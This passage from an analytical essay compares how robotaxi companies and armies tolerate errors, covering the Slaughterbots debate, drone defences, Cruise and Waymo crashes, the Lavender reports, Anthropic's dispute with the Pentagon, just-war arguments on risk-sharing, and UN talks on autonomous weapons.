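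Russell and three co-authors from the Future of Life Institute, which had funded the film, answered him point by point in January 2018. In his final reply, Scharre noted that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible (CNAS, 2018). The asymmetry claim itself was therefore hardly in dispute. They disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react, which he called a matter of sociology and politics as much as engineering.

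Both sides were partly right about production. Governments now make small attack drones in enormous numbers, as Russell expected, but they use them mainly against soldiers and equipment, and no government has openly built a fleet of tiny drones for killing civilians. A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the same absence three years after the film and concluded that such drones were "really not so easy or useful". Jack Watling, of the British defence institute RUSI, says in its *Drone Warfare* that cost would deter armies more than ethics would, because drones that can pick out individuals, communicate with each other and navigate a city would be very expensive.

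Cost is less of an obstacle for an attacker who accepts hitting anyone, because such an attacker doesn't need most of those abilities. The drone in Zaporizhzhia only had to reach a petrol station and recognise a tank.

Coordination between drones is still a technical gap. In 2021 Russell knew of no demonstration in which 10,000 drones fought as a unit. The largest he could recall involved about 250 drones using fairly simple tactics. He found it strange that publicly known systems weren't more advanced, since students could build much of the software. Nobody has shown that the six drones over Zaporizhzhia cooperated. But an indiscriminate attacker may not need much cooperation, as long as the drones don't all attack the same object.

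The sharpest disagreement was about defences. In the film, a salesman boasts that nothing can stop the drones. Scharre called this a "farce" and wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" would defeat them. Russell admitted to Crowder that a salesman would make that claim, but said he knew of no effective countermeasure either. A naval laser could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, and defensive drones would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attack might come.

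Soldiers' use of nets in Ukraine has shown that simple barriers can stop drones, as Scharre argued. But drones still cause most of the wounds there, even among troops who expect them and carry equipment to stop them. People at a petrol station have no such protection, and jamming doesn't affect a drone that has no radio link.

Numbers also work against the defender. If defences stop a fraction d of N drones, the expected number that get through is:

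N × (1 − d)

Defences that stop 90 percent of drones would let through 0.6 of six on average, but 1,000 of 10,000. To let through only one of 10,000, they would have to stop 99.99 percent, or four nines, and the requirement rises with every drone the attacker adds. The attacker can manage with Russell's one nine or less, while the people protecting a city need something closer to the reliability of a self-driving car. Current defences are far from that. Kallenborn recalled a study by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a modelled American destroyer, and about four typically got through.

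Scharre was more pessimistic than Russell in thinking that nothing could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already everywhere. The minicomputers in Zaporizhzhia, which reached Russia despite export controls, suggest that he was right. But he doubted that terrorists could use such weapons on a large scale. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he cited an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and predicted more such attacks, with more drones and greater autonomy, though probably not enough drones to count as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn's largest example from a non-state group is Islamic State's use of some 300 drones in one month during the battle of Mosul.

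Kallenborn compared this with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had perhaps a billion dollars and still failed to produce a working biological weapon. Russell replied that no company sells biological weapons, but several already sell autonomous weapons. He expects these to spread like the Kalashnikov rifle, of which he said 75 million are in private hands. If he is right, terrorists won't need the technical skill to build a swarm themselves.

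This is why Russell has suggested banning only small anti-personnel weapons if the major powers refuse a complete ban. Autonomous submarines and tanks would remain legal, since they are much harder to copy and sell on in large numbers. He compares the idea to a 19th-century St Petersburg treaty that banned explosive projectiles below about 400 grams but allowed larger shells. Such a ban would not stop someone from making a few dozen autonomous drones, but Russell thinks those would add little to what the same person could do with remote-controlled ones.

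## Who pays for mistakes and how that decides deployment

A robotaxi company that injures somebody may have to pay damages, and it can lose its permit. An army that kills a foreign civilian by mistake rarely faces anything comparable. This difference would affect how much error each tolerates even if generals and car makers cared equally about human life, because people deciding whether to deploy a system give most weight to the consequences they face themselves.

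The earlier rule for when a weapon should fire, P > Cw / (Cw + Cm), gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose the people who set this threshold feel only a fraction k of Cw, the cost of a wrongful engagement, because others bear the rest. They will then attack if:

P > (k × Cw) / (k × Cw + Cm)

The commander in the town required 99 percent certainty. With the same software, a commander who felt only a tenth of the consequences of killing a civilian would accept 91 percent, and one who felt a hundredth would accept 50 percent.

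### What a mistake costs a robotaxi company

People hurt by a robotaxi in the United States can sue the company. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Either agency can suspend the permits it issues.

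One accident proved costly for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is normally the safe response when a robotaxi's software can't interpret a situation, but here it made her injuries worse.

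Much of the punishment was for what Cruise told the authorities afterwards. The next day its staff tried to show DMV officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but didn't mention the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

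Cruise paid small fines: $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. It reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause, but Cruise had lost a year while Waymo expanded.

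The risk of losing the business can therefore matter far more to a company than compensation. If a serious crash has a 1 percent chance of ending a $10 billion business, the expected loss is $100 million, roughly ten times the reported settlement. All of Cruise's cars in California depended on the same permits, so one crash could take the whole fleet off the road.

The regulators were less severe with Waymo after one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that the child had only minor injuries. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, with more than five times the energy.

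NHTSA opened an investigation within days, and so did the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle this, because it seems to assume a driver going just as fast when the child appeared, and a careful driver might already have slowed down.

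Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. It said it had contacted NHTSA on the day of the collision, and it could point to a crash record much better than that of human drivers. The woman in San Francisco had far worse injuries than the child, so we can't tell from these two cases how much Waymo gained by being open. Regulators will evidently tolerate some injuries, even to a child, while they investigate.

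### Who bears the harm in war

The relatives of someone killed in a mistaken drone strike have much less power over the people responsible. The American law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims over wartime combat and anything that happens abroad. A 1950 Supreme Court ruling also generally prevents soldiers from suing the government over injuries in service. Since 1988, manufacturers of military equipment have had a strong legal defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them. The armed forces sometimes make condolence payments to families, but these are voluntary and often only a few thousand dollars.

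The victims of an autonomous weapon's mistakes are usually citizens of another country, so they can't vote against the politicians who approved it. They also get no direct benefit from the weapon, whereas pedestrians in a city with robotaxis can also ride in them.

Armies also keep most of the evidence secret, and no army publishes anything like the crash reports that let insurers check Waymo's safety claims. International rules may not change this. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts, would have required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might break the law of war. Internal reports may help an army correct its software, but outsiders can't use them to pressure the army.

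Caution also leads to deaths. Every month that an army waits for better software, jammers stop more of its drones and the enemy kills more of its pilots. Cities under attack by long-range drones need interceptors before anyone has finished testing them. Delay has a similar effect with self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in 2017 that, under most of the conditions they examined, allowing the cars on the roads when they are only 10 percent safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

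But delay affects regulators and commanders very differently. Nobody can identify the people who would have survived if a regulator had approved a car a year earlier, so the regulator gets blamed for crashes and very little for waiting. A commander knows the names of the soldiers who died while a weapon was still in testing, and may never hear about a civilian it kills by mistake. This partly explains the contrast Russell draws between the two standards.

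### Limits on what armies accept

Armies do face limits on which weapons they can use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy. Sari notes in EJIL: Talk! that the UN experts' broad definition could extend these reviews to equipment that is not itself a weapon. The treaty leaves states to run their own reviews and sets no maximum error rate.

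American policy is more detailed. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. Testing has to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to break off or get further instructions.

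The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as ships' guns, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it doesn't specify how low the probability has to be. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

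Fear of killing their own troops often restrains militaries more than either of these reviews. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Patriot accidents of 2003 led the Army to put its batteries on standby. Soldiers who expect a weapon to fire on them will refuse to work near it or find a way to switch it off.

Commanders also need to know roughly what a weapon will do. If infantry are to enter a village ten minutes after a drone attack, their commander has to be confident that no drones will still be attacking or searching for targets when they arrive. A second attack can make up for a missed target, but a drone that attacks the wrong thing at the wrong time may ruin the operation.

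These restraints protect an army's own soldiers much better than they protect foreign civilians. They are weakest for long-range weapons, because a road or petrol station 100 kilometres behind enemy lines has no friendly troops nearby but may have many civilians. The Hornet and the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia both operate in such places. An army could therefore be strict about autonomous weapons at the front and much less strict about them in an enemy city.

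### Lavender and the 10 percent error rate

The best-known report of an army accepting a particular error rate comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred marked people, found that about 90 percent were militants, and then allowed officers to use the lists without checking the underlying intelligence each time.

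Lavender suggested people to target, a human approved each one, and aircrews carried out the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon system. But one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. If that was typical, the people approving targets can't have caught many of the errors, much like the Patriot operator who accepted whatever was on the screen.

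According to the report, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at one point. If 10 percent of them were not militants, 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The system reportedly scored almost everybody in Gaza, which had a population of about 2.3 million, so wrongly marking only about one in 600 non-militants would have been enough to produce that many errors.

An officer who attacks when 90 percent certain that the target is a militant treats a wrongful killing as at most nine times as bad as letting a militant escape, because such attacks would, on average, kill nine militants for every person killed wrongly. This is only a rough guide to what the army accepted, because 90 percent is an average and some identifications on the list must have been less certain than others.

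The officers also described deaths that the army expected even when it had the right target. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In 100 strikes on junior militants, a 10 percent error rate would mean ten wrong targets, but that limit would allow up to 1,500 or 2,000 civilian deaths, which better recognition software would not prevent.

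The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The public can't check either account because the army has not released the data. If the officers are right, an army with human approval at every step knowingly accepted about one mistake in ten, which is close to the 90% reliability that Russell thinks a weapon needs. Russell was talking about misses, however, while these mistakes involved people who should not have been attacked at all.

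### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can set a stricter limit than their customers. Anthropic, an American AI company, sold the Pentagon its general-purpose model Claude under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (formerly Defense), told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term.

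The company refused on 26 February. Its chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He argued that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He didn't object to such weapons in principle, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

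Amodei said the department had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to remove the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement and wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. On this account, the dispute was about who decides which uses are acceptable, not about a particular weapon.

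Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on 27 February, and Anthropic promised the same day to challenge it in court (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026). Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting (Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation. The majority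 thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing things the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The rulings, as reported, concern how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the models are reliable enough for weapons.

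Amodei's judgement doesn't apply to the recognition software on drones in Ukraine either. He described the partially autonomous weapons used there as vital to the defence of democracy. A drone's recognition model does one narrow job, such as finding a truck in a camera image, and is small enough to run on a cheap onboard computer. A general-purpose model like Claude is far larger and usually runs in a data centre. It can read intelligence reports, plan an operation and direct other software, so it can fail in many more ways, and testing it on thousands of pictures of trucks wouldn't cover them.

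Amodei gave no error rate or test results, so his statement is an expert opinion from a company that knows its own model, not a measurement. Still, it shows that a supplier can consider a weapon too unreliable to sell even when it is technically possible and some customers want it. But one supplier can't impose this standard on everyone, because the Pentagon can buy from other companies.

### Whether critics hold weapons to a double standard

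Some philosophers think the public is too strict with autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that nearly every objection to them also applies to self-driving cars. Both can malfunction or be hacked, and in both cases it may be unclear who is responsible for a death. He complains that ethicists who write about cars try to solve these problems, while those who write about weapons treat them as grounds for a ban.

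Dombrovszki also doubts that driving in a city is easier to program than distinguishing soldiers from civilians. A car has to understand a police officer's hand signals and handle drivers who break the rules and pedestrians where they shouldn't be. This comes close to Russell's view, but Dombrovszki extends it to lawful killing, where the argument is weaker. He acknowledges that camouflage and deception are common on a battlefield, but thinks everybody there wants a clear distinction between combatants and civilians, which is plainly untrue of fighters who hide among civilians.

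He also expects autonomous weapons to operate only in militarised zones, where a malfunction would harm only combatants. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia show that this assumption is unsafe. His comparison works best for a weapon confined to an area without civilians. A faulty car may well endanger more innocent people than such a weapon would if it malfunctioned.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser noticed the double standard in 2015 and tried to find an objection that applies only to weapons. They imagine a sociopath who joins an army in a just war. He obeys the law of war and kills only combatants, but other people's suffering is never a reason for him to hold back. They argue that if there is something wrong with sending him to kill, there is also something wrong with sending a machine, because a machine can't act for moral reasons either.

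Driverless cars also face life-and-death decisions, such as which way to steer when a crash is unavoidable. Purves and his co-authors give two reasons to treat cars differently from weapons. People build cars to make travel safer, whereas lethal decisions are part of a weapon's normal use. Cars also face such decisions far less often than weapons would. Even so, Purves and his co-authors accept that their argument might count against cars, and say it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet their standard for life-and-death decisions.

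Dombrovszki answers that only the deaths of people who are not legitimate targets should count, which makes the difference in frequency much smaller. He also thinks only the commanders need the right intentions, since armies want machines to follow orders without motives of their own. The second answer is better. A soldier who fires artillery at coordinates may not know whom the shell will hit or why, and few people think this makes the shelling wrong if the commander had good reasons for it. But the commander can have good reasons for a particular death only if he knows enough about the person the weapon will select.

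The argument from moral reasons implies that even an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake would be wrong to use, so it does not help in deciding whether an error rate of one wrongful engagement in a thousand is acceptable.

### How to share the risk fairly

Simpson and Müller (2015) try to answer that question in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering, where it means how reliable a system is required to be. A tolerance level concerns what people ought to accept, whereas error tolerance, as used so far, concerns what they do accept.

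The first example is a bridge that engineers could build to survive a once-in-300-years rainstorm, though the money might do more good elsewhere. If they build a weaker bridge and such a storm destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. But somebody is to blame if the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, or because a driver took a seven-ton truck over it when the limit was five tons.

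Simpson and Müller use this to answer the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender, because the designers couldn't predict what it would do, the commander didn't order it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. They reply that people who deploy weapons that can't be trusted are responsible for what the weapons do, just as adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for what the children do. They blame engineers who build a weapon below the required standard, commanders who use it outside its limits, and governments that fail to regulate it. Some wrongful deaths may remain for which nobody is to blame, because the weapon met a reasonable standard and still failed.

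The remaining question is whether any wrongful deaths are acceptable. One objection is that an army with robots protects its own soldiers by shifting risk onto foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller examine this using the example of a population of 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. The policies below, two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman, reduce the expected number of deaths in different ways.

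| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everybody | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everybody | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everybody | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everybody safer than before. H would be fairer than G, with the same number of deaths.

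Simpson and Müller think that good autonomous weapons would resemble G. Let r1 be the risk of wrongful death that civilians face from an army of human soldiers, and r2 the risk from an army that includes autonomous weapons. If r2 is lower than r1, the attacking soldiers are out of danger and the civilians are safer too. The civilians have no reason to prefer the human army, and H is not available, because the machines take all of the risk away from one side's soldiers but only some of it from the civilians. The weapons therefore have to meet two conditions:

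- r2 must be lower than r1.
- r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Under these conditions, using a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants could be permissible, but only if human soldiers would do worse and nobody could build a better weapon. The first condition resembles Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers. The second is stricter, since a car that is safer than human drivers would still fail it if engineers could feasibly make the car safer.

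In 2015 Simpson and Müller expected weapons that attack armoured vehicles on Ukraine's eastern border to meet both conditions, and possibly also weapons that target Islamic State's pickup trucks with mounted machine guns. Tanks are still the most plausible case. Pickups are a harder case because civilians may own the same model, and Simpson and Müller admit that combatants would soon learn to disguise their vehicles.

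The conditions are also hard to check. Armies don't collect the data needed to measure r1, and r2 depends on the number of attacks as well as their accuracy. If an autonomous weapon halves the share of attacks that kill civilians, but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, the risk to civilians rises by 50 percent. Simpson and Müller accept that such weapons might make wars more likely, and partly for this reason they don't claim that meeting both conditions is enough to justify using them.

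Remotely piloted drones raise a further problem for the case for autonomy, because they already keep soldiers out of danger while letting a pilot approve or refuse each target. Where the radio link works and the pilot has time to look, removing this check would break the second condition if the check prevents even a few wrongful attacks. Full autonomy would be easier to defend where jamming or speed makes approval impossible, provided it is still safer for civilians than the alternatives.

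### What states agreed in Geneva

Simpson and Müller want governments to regulate these weapons rather than ban them, and to license them only after thorough testing. States have discussed similar requirements at the UN. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft from the group of governmental experts required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", with tests in realistic and varied conditions. A December 2025 draft would also have had states limit where and how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes. It would have had them ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, but it set no numerical error rate.

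On 4 September, the experts agreed on a final report. Their chair told a preparatory meeting that the report included a requirement for human judgement and control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that important paragraphs had been deleted after a few delegations demanded last-minute changes. Russia's delegate accepted that humans should have control, but wanted each state to decide how, and saw no need for additional restrictions.

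The November conference made none of this binding. It agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, although Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on one (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a stricter text. For now, each state decides, within existing law, how reliable its autonomous weapons must be and how much control people keep over them.
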